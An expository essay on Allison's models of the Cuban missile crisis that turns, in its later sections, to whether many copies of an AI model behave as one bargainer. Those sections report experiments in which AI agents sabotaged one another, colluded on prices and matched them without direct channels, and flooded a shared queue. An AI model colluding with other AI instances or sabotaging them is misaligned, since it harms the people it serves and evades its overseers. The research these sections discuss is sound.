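Soviet nuclear warheads arrived in Cuba on 4 October and stayed until 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). American intelligence did not detect them during that time. Some were for short-range tactical weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an invading army.

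The one-player model gives two reasons to doubt that such weapons were in Cuba or that anyone would use them. Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion only if the other side knows about them, and the Soviet Union kept these secret. In Allison's Model I account, it would also have been "wildly irrational" for the Soviet Union to answer a smaller American attack with nuclear weapons, since this would have meant its own destruction. Both arguments are about leaders in Moscow, but if the Americans had invaded, Soviet units with nuclear weapons nearby would have been fighting for their lives, and Moscow would have had to rely on them to obey its rules. Colonel Beloborodov, who commanded the warheads, later said that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war". Moscow had chosen to send the warheads, so Model II explains the danger they created better than it explains why they were there.

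### When safety measures fail

High-reliability theorists argue that good design and management can prevent serious accidents even with dangerous technology. Their main example is the American aircraft carrier. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists their recommendations, including backup channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a danger, constant training, and learning from near misses. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems whose parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw and where events move too quickly for anyone to step in.

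Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, tested both theories on American nuclear forces. This was a hard test for normal accident theory, because these forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid mistakes. The cases include the Cuban missile crisis, the later history of the early-warning system and the crash of a B-52 near Thule, Greenland.

One of the 1962 cases, which Arms Control Wonk also retells, took place at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. An Atlas missile was ready for a test launch when the military went on alert. Crews armed other missiles at the base with nuclear warheads, but the people running the test followed their schedule and launched the Atlas on 26 October. Anyone in Moscow who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the launch for the first shot of a war.

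In another case, a safety device caused the danger. On the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring caused the alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin to signal fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the alert, so they believed war had started. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

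The Volk Field incident shows why backups can give less protection than expected. Suppose two independent warning systems each give a false alarm on one day in 100. Both will do so on the same day only about once in 10,000 days, so waiting for both alarms before acting is a strong protection. If a single fault can set off both, much of that protection is lost, and the officers who rely on it may not know.

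None of these incidents led to an accidental nuclear war, so they do not settle the argument. A high-reliability theorist can say that somebody caught every error in time. Sagan replies that the organizations were less safe than they looked, and that lack of understanding, political manoeuvring and cover-ups limited what anyone learned from the incidents. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) find the high-reliability conclusions of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. They want engineers to address safety across the whole system. The Volk Field case fits this view, because the guard and the pilots all did their jobs.

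### Escalation without an accident

A war can also escalate when no equipment fails and everyone follows orders, a process Posen calls inadvertent escalation. He made this argument about a possible war between NATO and the Soviet Union in northern Europe in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) and developed it in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992). A navy hunts enemy submarines to protect its convoys, and an air force bombs radars to protect its planes. Some of those submarines carry nuclear missiles, and some of the radars warn of nuclear attack. The enemy sees its nuclear forces weakening and has to consider using them before it loses them. Each step has an ordinary military reason, but together they could lead to a nuclear war that neither government chose.

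The Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* lists the three main causes that Posen identified: offensive military doctrine, the confusion of battle, and the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety threaten the other. Model II adds that leaders may miss the danger because they approve a campaign in outline and the services fill in the targets from existing plans.

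The problem persists. In 2019, the Pentagon acknowledged that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could also damage China's control of its nuclear weapons, according to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*. If China saw the United States as a single actor with one plan, it would probably interpret such an attack as an attempt to disarm it.

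Game theorists can include this risk while still treating each side as a single player. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* models a challenger and a defender who both know that a conventional war might turn nuclear by accident. That prospect makes war worse for the challenger, so in some cases the defender can deter an attack with smaller conventional forces than it would need without nuclear weapons, though in other cases it needs larger ones. The size of the forces it needs depends partly on how likely the accident is, and estimating that requires studying the organizations that might cause it.

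### Routines that hold people back

Routines also prevented trouble in 1962. According to Bouchard, Kennedy and McNamara controlled the Navy mostly through written orders and rules of engagement, which say when a unit may use force. Kennedy personally decided which ships to board but left the method to the Navy. The officers who boarded the *Marucla* followed a standard manual, and their superiors did not direct them during the boarding. Crews hunting submarines mostly kept to peacetime procedures and signalled with practice charges or hand grenades. If the 2002 account is right, a rule about when to fire also helped prevent B-59 from firing its torpedo.

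The Navy's routines could also change. It adopted McNamara's surfacing signals within a day, although Allison's model seems to predict resistance to civilian interference. Bouchard does not think this refutes the model, because the signals gave the Navy a tactic it could not normally use in peacetime.

The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* recalls that for about twenty-five years after the crisis, most Americans who wrote about it treated it as Kennedy's finest hour. The peaceful ending counts against the idea that organizations drag helpless leaders into war. Kennedy had picked a slow operation, in which a ship could follow another for hours before anyone had to act, and Khrushchev had decided early not to challenge it. But one peaceful ending is weak evidence of how likely war was. Bouchard, who did not know about B-59's torpedo,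 found no serious incident between the two navies. This surprised him, and he warned against expecting the same in future crises.

The leaders' conduct also mattered. Bouchard argues that because Kennedy and Khrushchev were exchanging messages, either could respond to an incident with a protest and wait to learn what it meant. The shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba was an exception, since the United States appears never to have asked for an explanation. Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms the next day, before American leaders had to decide what the shootdown meant.

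## Officials who bargain with one another

Kennedy's advisers disagreed about what to do from the day they learned of the missiles in Cuba. Allison's Model III starts from such disagreements. It treats a government's top officials as players in a game, and the government's action as the result of their bargaining. Allison thinks this bargaining is unavoidable when officials share power and hold different views on questions that could lead to nuclear war.

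Under Model II, a government's action can go wrong even when everyone in it wants the same thing, because units do what they have rehearsed. Model III explains how an action can look senseless because the orders were a compromise, even if every unit carried them out perfectly. Suppose a foreign ministry wants talks with a neighbour and no troops on the border, while the defence ministry wants ten brigades there and no talks. They settle on talks and two brigades. Two brigades are too few to defend the border but enough to alarm the neighbour, so both ministries may think the compromise worse than either plan. Replacing one of the ministers might have prevented this outcome, but better training would not have.

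### Players, stakes and channels

Allison's players are "men in jobs". In the American government they include the president, department heads, their staffs and the officials below them, and sometimes members of Congress and journalists. A job brings duties as well as advantages. The secretary of state has to advise the president, work with the defence secretary, negotiate abroad, speak for the administration in Congress and defend the State Department. If he gives way to the defence secretary to stay close to the president, he loses some of his own officials' loyalty.

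This reasoning underlies the model's best-known line, "where you stand depends on where you sit". Allison's example is an argument over the B-36 bomber in the late 1940s. Nobody was surprised when Admiral Radford testified that the plane was a bad gamble with national security, or when Stuart Symington, the Air Force secretary, said that it could destroy distant targets that armies might need years to reach.

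The players care about the national interest as they see it, but also about their organizations, the programmes they have backed, their friends and their own careers. Their influence depends on their formal authority and expertise, how skilfully they use both, and what other players think of their chances. Losing a fight damages a player's reputation, so sensible players pick fights they can win.

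Governments also have regular routes for handling each kind of issue, which Allison first called "circuits" and later "action-channels". A circuit determines who takes part, when they can speak and which department carries out the decision. Weapons purchases, for example, go through the annual budget, while an embassy's request for instructions passes through the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House. Because of deadlines, busy officials deal with whatever they must settle that day. Allison thinks this pressure makes advisers sound surer than they are, because an adviser who admits that a question is almost evenly balanced will lose to more confident colleagues.

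A government's actions are then a "collage" of major decisions, the results of smaller fights, and mistakes, and nobody need have intended the overall result. A leader who wants many people to support a decision may keep it vague so that each can accept it for different reasons. The vagueness also makes it easy for officials who dislike the decision to delay it or ignore parts of it when they carry it out.

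### From air strike to blockade

Allison's account of the blockade begins weeks before the discovery of the missiles. Congressional elections were coming in November, and Republicans were attacking Kennedy over Cuba. On 4 and 13 September he replied that the Soviet weapons there were defensive and that he would act if offensive ones appeared. These statements answered his critics but left him little choice but to act when the missiles did appear.

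Kennedy's statements also affected what his officials were willing to say. McCone, the CIA director, had told him in August that he suspected the Soviet Union of preparing to send missiles, and Kennedy had received the idea coolly. In September McCone repeated the warning in a series of telegrams from his honeymoon on the French Riviera, but his deputy was reluctant to circulate them outside the CIA. Model II explains that month's mistaken intelligence estimate by the slow movement of reports, and Model III also takes into account that the estimate was what the president wanted to hear.

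Once the photographs arrived, each member of the ExComm, the committee Kennedy assembled for the crisis, saw a different problem. McNamara argued at first that "a missile is a missile" and that it hardly mattered whether one came from Cuba or the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, saw a chance to get rid of Castro. Kennedy felt that Khrushchev had lied to him personally, and he wanted an air strike on the missiles.

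In Allison's telling, the air strike might then have gone ahead if any one of several lucky circumstances had been missing. McNamara, who had the highest standing in the cabinet, came to support the blockade once he understood that the president wanted a strong response. Robert Kennedy said that a surprise attack would make his brother resemble the Japanese leader who planned Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel and speechwriter, also supported the blockade. The Joint Chiefs, McCone, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and one of his predecessors, Dean Acheson, supported the air strike. Allison thinks the president cared more about who these people were than how well they argued. The Air Force's doubts about a limited strike then gave him a practical reason to drop it.

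Kennedy tentatively chose the blockade on Thursday 18 October. The next day the Joint Chiefs delayed his departure for a campaign trip to press their case again, and he told his brother and Sorensen to "pull the group together quickly". When supporters of an air strike reopened the question that morning, Robert Kennedy said the president could not possibly order one. Acheson did not come back on Saturday and went to his farm in Maryland. Allison argues that if the crisis had come in April 1961, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen would not have been in the room, the military would have had more influence, and the government would most probably have chosen an air strike.

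Kennedy secretly recorded many of these meetings. The tapes support Allison's point about the September statements, though he had no access to them when he wrote his early accounts. On the first evening, Kennedy remarked that he should have said the United States did not care about missiles in Cuba. Since he had instead said it would not accept them, he thought doing nothing would now increase the danger.

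The tapes fit Allison's portrait of Robert Kennedy less well. Allison describes him as looking for an alternative to the air strike from the outset. But at that same evening meeting, Kennedy asked whether an incident at Guantánamo or the sinking of a ship could give the United States a reason to intervene. Both brothers seem to have changed their minds within days, perhaps in response to arguments as much as through bargaining.

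### The missiles in Turkey

The United States had Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet border. On 20 October Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested offering to withdraw them, along with others in Italy, if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. He also proposed giving up the base at Guantánamo. In Allison's account, Kennedy rejected both ideas, and McCone and others attacked Stevenson sharply. Allison repeats speculation that Kennedy had deliberately exposed Stevenson to their attacks so that the blockade would look like the moderate choice.

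Allison also wrote that Kennedy had ordered the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey before the crisis, but the records contain no such order. The closest is a directive of August 1962 in which Kennedy asked what the Defense Department could do to get them out. The missiles' presence in Turkey that October is therefore not an example of officials failing to carry out a president's order.

The minutes of the 20 October meeting also make Kennedy's reply to Stevenson look less like a refusal. He agreed that the United States would at some point have to give up the Jupiters if the Soviet Union raised the matter, but he did not want to offer them first. Khrushchev publicly demanded their removal on 27 October. In that day's taped discussions, Kennedy argued repeatedly that most of the world would think the exchange fair, while many of his advisers warned that it would damage NATO. That evening Robert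 Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles would be out of Turkey in four or five months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Only a few members of the ExComm knew. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

This counts against the picture of the president as one bargainer among many, since Kennedy got the settlement he wanted despite his advisers' objections. But rather than simply overrule them, he made the decision in a smaller group and hid it from the rest of the committee, from Congress and from his allies, as a leader might if he expected it to hurt him politically. He was bargaining with Moscow and with his own side at once, a situation the political scientist Robert Putnam later called a two-level game.

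One of Allison's general claims fits the episode well. He expected the American and Soviet leaders to be more sensitive to each other's problems than any of their colleagues would be, because both lived with daily responsibility for nuclear war. He therefore thought private communication between them would offer the best hope of ending a crisis.

### Whether the president can simply decide

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objected that Model III hides the president's power. The president appoints department heads and can dismiss them, influences their budgets and standing, and decides who gets to speak to him. Robert Kennedy's position as attorney general gave him no claim to a part in the missile crisis, but he took part because his brother wanted him there. After the U-2 was lost over Cuba on 27 October, the ExComm decided to bomb an anti-aircraft missile base, and President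 Kennedy stopped it.

Krasner argues that the most important American decision of the crisis was to refuse to accept the missiles or rely on diplomacy alone. Only Kennedy could make that decision, and another president might have chosen differently. Allison lists the political damage Kennedy would have suffered by doing nothing, and Krasner replies that Kennedy chose how much weight to give it. Krasner also considers the model dangerous for democracy. Voters cannot sensibly punish a president for decisions he did not control, so the model gives leaders an excuse for their failures.

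Krasner also examined the ten-day delay before the U-2 flight of 14 October. He attributed only five days of it, from 4 to 9 October, to the quarrel between the Air Force and the CIA. An engine failure and bad weather accounted for the rest.

Robert Art, another early critic, argued that a president and his senior advisers often share an outlook. Bendor and Hammond quote his point that they were unanimous about the need for force in Korea and the Dominican Republic, which leaves little for a bargaining model to explain. Art added that a president has more freedom when his advisers are divided, because he can choose whose side to take.

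Defenders of Model III can reply that a president's authority has limits. Officials may have friends in Congress who can make trouble for him, and they usually know more than he does about their own subjects. Bendor and Hammond accept both points but doubt that officials' greater knowledge leads to bargaining. An official who exploits the president's ignorance does better to keep quiet, since trying to bargain openly would alert him.

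Krasner concedes that departments may make policy when the president is not paying attention. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study in which Wilfrid Kohl found that bureaucratic politics flourished mostly where the president and his aides ignored an issue or had no clear view of it. Krasner also found Allison more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they make them, although one of his examples was an order to move the blockade line that Kennedy probably never gave.

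Recent evidence suggests that advisers influence even leaders with firm views. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how hawkish 1,134 Cold War decision-makers were. The more hawks dominated the debate, the more likely governments were to choose conflict, even after allowing for the leader's own disposition. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that advisers only reflect the president who picked them. In *The Role of Advisors* (2025), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues treat the missile crisis as a case in which advisers shaped policy, but add that leaders design the procedures that regulate their advisers' influence.

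### Whether office predicts position

The ExComm fits poorly with "where you stand depends on where you sit". The Joint Chiefs wanted to use force, as the line predicts, but McNamara, who was responsible for the armed forces, began as one of the least warlike members. Acheson held no office. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the president and had no department's interests to defend. Krasner found the same mismatch in the 1966 and 1967 debates over Vietnam, when the defence secretary argued for diplomacy and the secretary of state sided with the military.

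Allison had allowed for such cases by saying that officials also bring "baggage" to their jobs, such as past commitments, personal debts and strong feelings about particular issues. They surely do, but this weakens the prediction. If we can attribute McNamara's view to his office when he is hawkish and to his baggage when he is not, no view he could have taken would count against the model.

The debate continued long after Krasner. *Allison and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Smith 1980) reviewed the bureaucratic politics model as an account of how governments make foreign policy. In 1992, the political scientist David Welch doubted that an official's post reliably indicated his preferences. Hoyt, reviewing the debate after the second edition of Allison's book, still found Model III the most visible and elaborate framework for describing how officials arrive at a foreign policy.

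An adviser's office may have its greatest effect on what the adviser knows. A defence ministry spends its time on an enemy's weapons and a foreign ministry on its politics, so their heads will bring different facts to a meeting even if they want the same outcome. Office also predicts an adviser's position better on some subjects than on others. Allison claimed high reliability mainly for matters such as budgets and weapons purchases, where a department's interest is easy to identify. Office is probably a much weaker guide in a crisis that could end in nuclear war.

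### Three models with loose joints

Officials can quarrel bitterly even when they share the same goals. Bendor and Hammond distinguish disagreements over what to achieve from those over what will work, and they think much of the ExComm's argument may have been about what would work. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs could both have wanted the missiles removed without a nuclear war but expected different results from an air strike. Officials who share goals in this way have good reason to try persuading each other before they offer concessions. The two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart in practice, because an official whose goals differ from the president's may find it wise to talk only about methods.

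This is part of a larger complaint that Allison never clearly specified his assumptions. Bendor and Hammond classify models by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether they share goals, whether they reason perfectly and whether they have complete information. Models II and III can both belong to the class with several decision-makers, conflicting goals, imperfect reasoning and incomplete information. Evidence that a government has these features therefore does not show which of the two models is right.

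Some of Allison's predictions also do not follow from his premises. Under Model III, he predicts that an ad hoc group around the president will make the central decisions in a nuclear crisis. This was true in 1962, but the idea that policy results from bargaining does not imply it, so the prediction's success is little evidence of bargaining.

Under Model II, Allison reasons that because organizations follow simple rules, their behaviour will be simple to predict. Bendor and Hammond refute this with a formula. Suppose an agency sets a figure between 0 and 1 each year by taking last year's figure, *x*, and calculating 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*). If it starts at 0.4, the next six figures are about 0.89, 0.37, 0.86, 0.44, 0.91 and 0.29. An outsider would probably think them random, although the agency always follows its rule. Bendor and Hammond do not claim that any real agency works this way, but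 one such rule is enough to show that the inference is invalid.

They also reject the inference that organizations must share the limits of individuals, because an organization can be more reliable than any of its parts. The US Navy, for example, had several teams work independently on a key part of its Polaris missile. If three teams each have an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1/2)<sup>3</sup>, or seven in eight, provided that nothing makes them all fail together.

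Another problem with Model III is that it includes almost everything, even differences in officials' metabolism, yet barely covers hierarchy, which affects who argues with whom. Bendor and Hammond describe a plan to reorganize the American forces after the Second World War into separate commands for limited war, all-out war and continental defence. The Air Force and the Navy disagreed about whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or sea. The plan would have moved that dispute inside the command for all-out war, where a different person would have settled it, perhaps differently, much as the order of voting decides the result when a majority's preferences form a cycle. Bernstein finds that the 1999 edition of Allison's book leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

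### Observations that could tell the models apart

Model III's boldest claim is that a government may do something that none of its leaders would have chosen. To test it, a historian needs to know what each player wanted before the bargaining began and what each gave up. The ExComm is a weak example. Kennedy moved from the air strike to the blockade, but Bendor and Hammond find no sign in Allison's own account that Kennedy accepted the blockade in exchange for anything else. By the end, he and his closest advisers preferred it. A single player who learned more about the risks of a strike might have made the same change.

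Changes of personnel offer a better test. If a government reverses its policy soon after one official replaces another, while its circumstances stay the same, that supports Model III. If the new officials want a different policy but their departments carry on as before, that supports Model II. The evidence for Model I is strongest when the same officials change course because the policy's drawbacks or chances of success have changed. None of these tests is conclusive, since a leader may replace an official because he has already decided on a new policy.

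Allison proposed a test of this kind for the end of wars. Under Model II, a losing state's first approaches to the enemy will be clumsy, because no organization rehearses a surrender and the troops may keep fighting while the diplomats ask for terms. Under Model III, the war's strongest supporters rarely admit that it is lost, but some of their colleagues have usually doubted the war from the start, and peace comes when power shifts to them. From this, Allison predicted in 1968 that North Vietnam would surrender only after a change of leaders or of the balance of power among them. The prediction was never tested, because North Vietnam won the war in 1975.

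## The case for treating many instances as one bargainer

The officials Allison describes disagree partly because they have spent years in different departments and have reputations to protect. Copies of an AI model have no such careers, share the same training and weights, and can give each other the full record of their work in seconds. If governments fail to behave like a single actor mainly because people differ, a system made of copies might fit the unitary model better than any government does.

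### Which thing would be the player

A human negotiator has one body, one memory and one set of goals, so it is clear who the party to the talks is. An AI system may not have just one of each, which makes the party harder to identify. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that grow from one root system. Any trunk can fall without the others, yet by some estimates the grove is the largest single organism on Earth.

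Kulveit warns that many AI safety plans pit AI systems against each other, although the outcome of a game depends on who the players are. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. Anyone can stage such a fight, but a real one is very hard to have because whatever controls each hand knows too much about what the other will do.

*The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI models represent themselves, lists six things that a person talking to an AI might be talking to. They are the weights, a character or persona, a single conversation, a scaffolded system, a line of successive models, and all the instances running at once. The company that developed the model is a further candidate. In the dispute between firms A and B, the main options look like this:

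| Candidate | What it would be in the dispute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every copy of the model, whoever is using it | May include firm B's system |
| Persona | The character that the model presents, such as Claude | May appear on both sides |
| Instance | The subagent that exchanges messages with firm B | Cannot file a lawsuit |
| Scaffolded team | Firm A's six instances with their tools and records | Members have different instructions and information |
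| Developer | The company that trained the model | Usually has no stake in the outcome |

The weights and the persona are poor candidates for the bargainer because firm B may be using the same model. Kulveit adds that one set of weights can support several characters, and that further training could probably move a character to different weights. The developer can retrain or withdraw the model, which may matter for a promise lasting years, but it normally doesn't care how two customers divide 100 units of computing capacity. The scaffolded team is the best candidate because it can both speak for firm A and take the dispute to court, though this doesn't show that its members act as one.

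Sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a goal. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes several tests of whether two actions come from one AI, including whether the same weights produced both, whether both drew on the same context or stored notes, and whether training rewarded them together. A developer could have one model play red, blue and green in a game, and reward each colour's moves only for that colour's score. The three players would share their weights and even their context, but training would push each to win for itself. A developer could also have Claude and one of OpenAI's GPT models take turns and reward them as a single player, which would give two sets of weights the same incentive.

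How a model sees itself may also matter. *The Artificial Self* argues that a system that identified with its weights might try to prevent changes to them, while one that identified with a collective might sacrifice some instances for the rest. In the paper's experiments, telling a model to adopt a different identity could change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. Different models leaned towards different identities, and a model's account of its own nature shifted with the assumptions of whoever was talking to it, even when the conversation was about something else. Firm A may therefore be able to make its system more like one player through its instructions, but firm B can't be sure the effect will last through the talks.

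### Shared weights and shared goals

The simplest argument for unity is that training puts a model's dispositions into its weights, so every copy has them. *The Artificial Self* predicts that instances of one model will have more reliably aligned preferences than an arbitrary group of people. They would then spend less effort settling conflicts of interest.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made a version of this argument about emulations, software that would reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain closely enough to do its work. An employer could save an emulation in its best state, test the saved version exhaustively for loyalty, and make as many copies as it liked. Experience would gradually change the copies' values, so each would work for a limited time and then accept deletion and replacement by a fresh copy. Shulman uses the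 term **superorganism** for a group whose members will sacrifice themselves in this way for shared aims. He expects competition to favour such groups, because workers who are always at their best could outbid others for computing power.

Instances of a language model already work in a rather similar way, since a new one can start each task from the same state.

Shulman also explains why copies might care about each other even if the original cared only about its own future. Suppose an emulation is about to become two copies and cares equally about both. It will get more of what it wants if each copy also cares about the other, so it has reason to shape them that way before copying.

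How much a war harms a player depends on whether the player is the group or each of its members. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. For inhabitants who value their own lives, striking first means a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could copy its lost members onto new hardware, so the loss would be no worse for it than an ordinary day's deletions.

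In Fearon's terms, such a group has a low cost of fighting. If A's cost in the dispute over 100 units fell from 10 units to 2, the least it would accept would rise from 50 to 58. The bargaining range would shrink to between 58 and 70, so fewer settlements would satisfy both sides.

Copying could also make some agreements easier to enforce. Shulman describes two distrustful states, each run by copies from a different superorganism, that want to restrict a dangerous technology. They could form inspection teams of copies from both sides, limit the inspectors to short public messages, and regularly reset them to a saved state so that they retained no secrets. Each state could then admit inspectors it would otherwise have to refuse.

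The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. He points out that species and human organizations tend to share values strongly on a small scale, as in a team or a firm, and much less on a large one. Copies that adapt to different jobs may also diverge in ways that are hard to merge, and an employer that allows only short-lived copies of one version loses much of what they might have learned. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights would achieve most of the gains Shulman describes.

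Hanson's worry about drifting values matters less for negotiations that last an afternoon than for a system that accumulates notes over months. His doubt about coordination applies in both cases, since a team can share a goal and still fail because its members know different things.

Copies can also have the same disposition but opposite interests. If one model works for both firms and tries to get the best deal for whichever firm it represents, its two instances work toward opposite results. In one of Anthropic's experiments, copies with incompatible tasks sabotaged each other. Shared weights therefore support treating firm A's instances as one player only if their instructions also agree.

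### Copies that can predict one another

An instance that cannot contact the others can use its own preferences as a guide to theirs, whereas an ambassador who cannot reach the capital has to guess what the foreign minister would want. Kulveit argues that this could let instances coordinate without exchanging messages. A system's expectation about how another with the same training will act is evidence about its own behavior, and its own choice is evidence about what the other will choose.

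The prisoner's dilemma shows how much copies of an AI system could gain by acting as one player. Two copies each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other copy does, so two separate players would both defect and get 1 point each. A single player choosing for both would have them cooperate and get 3 each.

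Suppose the copies make the same choice with probability *q*, whichever choice that is. A copy that cooperates can expect 3*q* points. A copy that defects can expect *q* + 5(1 − *q*), which equals 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which treats a player's choice as evidence about the world, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the choice would cause. Since one copy's choice does not cause the other's, a causal reasoner would defect even against an exact duplicate. The argument therefore depends on both how the model reasons and how similar its copies are, and Kulveit does not test it.

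Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides some evidence of how similar instances of one model are. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 would both have used that name about 35 percent of the time. That is well below 71 percent, but the agents could have chosen almost any name, and nobody had asked them to match.

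The pattern also appeared in less technical work. In a writers' workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though no one had given them a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate.

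**Correlated behaviour** is the tendency of copies of one model to make the same choice, or the same mistake, in similar situations. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all run on Claude.

Acting alike can be the wrong choice for a team. If two of firm A's subagents both decide to read the first half of firm B's records, nobody reads the second half. Even if each predicts the other perfectly, neither may have a reason to be the one that switches. A single player would avoid this problem by reading one half and then the other.

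Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A shared forum where agents agree on rules might help, but Anthropic says that whether it does depends on the agents' instructions and motives and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

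### Acting alike for separate reasons

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly hurt their scores. A single player trying to get the highest total would have cooperated, so it is more likely that each agent was looking after its own score and reached the same bad decision as the others. An observer who noticed only that they moved together would have mistaken them for one player.

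The pricing experiment is harder to interpret. Three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs played a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Each agent was trying to maximize its own profit. The standard prediction for a single round is that rivals will undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public board of listings.

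The sellers looked like one player because a company that owned all the shops would also have kept prices up. But separate rivals can do the same out of self-interest if they compete repeatedly. Suppose four sellers buy items at 10 each, and in every round 100 customers will each pay up to 20 for one. If all four charge 20, each earns 250 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 takes every customer and earns 900 that round, but nothing afterwards if the others respond by selling at cost. Keeping to 20 earns it 1,000 over four rounds, so a seller that expects the market to continue indefinitely does better by not undercutting.

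Similar models may have helped the sellers settle on a price without talking, but Anthropic reports no comparison with sellers that ran on very different ones. Human firms also sometimes collude, yet they remain separate firms with separate owners. If one seller could later earn more by leaving the agreement, a single owner of all the shops would forbid it, while a cartel would have to hope that the seller stayed.

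### Variation between runs

A counterpart that wants to predict firm A's system also needs to know whether the system would do the same thing twice. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this by splitting a model's error into bias, which is the error in its average answer over many runs, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average. With squared errors, the total is bias² plus variance.

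For example, suppose firm A's true chance of winning in court is 0.6. A model that answers 0.8 every time has a squared error of 0.04, all of it from bias. A model that answers 0.5 in half its runs and 0.9 in the other half has an average answer of 0.7, so its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.04. Variance therefore makes up 80 percent of its total error of 0.05.

The errors are similar in size but affect the negotiation differently. The consistent model would have firm A demand at least 70 units, while the inconsistent one would have it demand at least 40 or at least 80, depending on the run. Firm B will concede up to 70, so with the inconsistent model, whether the firms can settle depends on chance.

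Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain some of this. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still less consistent in their errors, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

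Increasing model size did not reliably make errors more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

Averaging helped more. When the researchers combined o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. If firm A averaged four independent answers from the inconsistent model above, it would cut the variance from 0.04 to 0.01, but the average would still be too high by 0.1. Firm A can do this with an estimate but not with an offer that firm B has already accepted, and the researchers note that actions in the world often can't be undone.

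The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence" and concludes that advanced AI may fail more like an industrial accident than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with whether a system has a goal. A model with almost no error would count as highly incoherent if most of that error came from variance, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. A reply from the paper's side accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

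These objections matter less for bargaining, where consistency between runs is itself important. The findings also need not conflict with the 18 identical branch names, because the experiments measured different things. Agents chose the branch name near the start of a task, when their contexts were similar, while variance accounted for more of the error after long reasoning. Copies may well resemble each other most in their first moves and less as their work gets longer. If so, firm B should find it easier to predict the system's opening offer than its response to the tenth offer.

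### Cheap copies and shared records

Governments lose information at every step between an embassy and a president. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company that loses hardly any. AI does every job, and copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive replace its 30,000 middle managers. These copies review every change to the code and handle all negotiations. A central copy keeps sending out specialized copies and absorbing what they learn through summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or changes to its weights.

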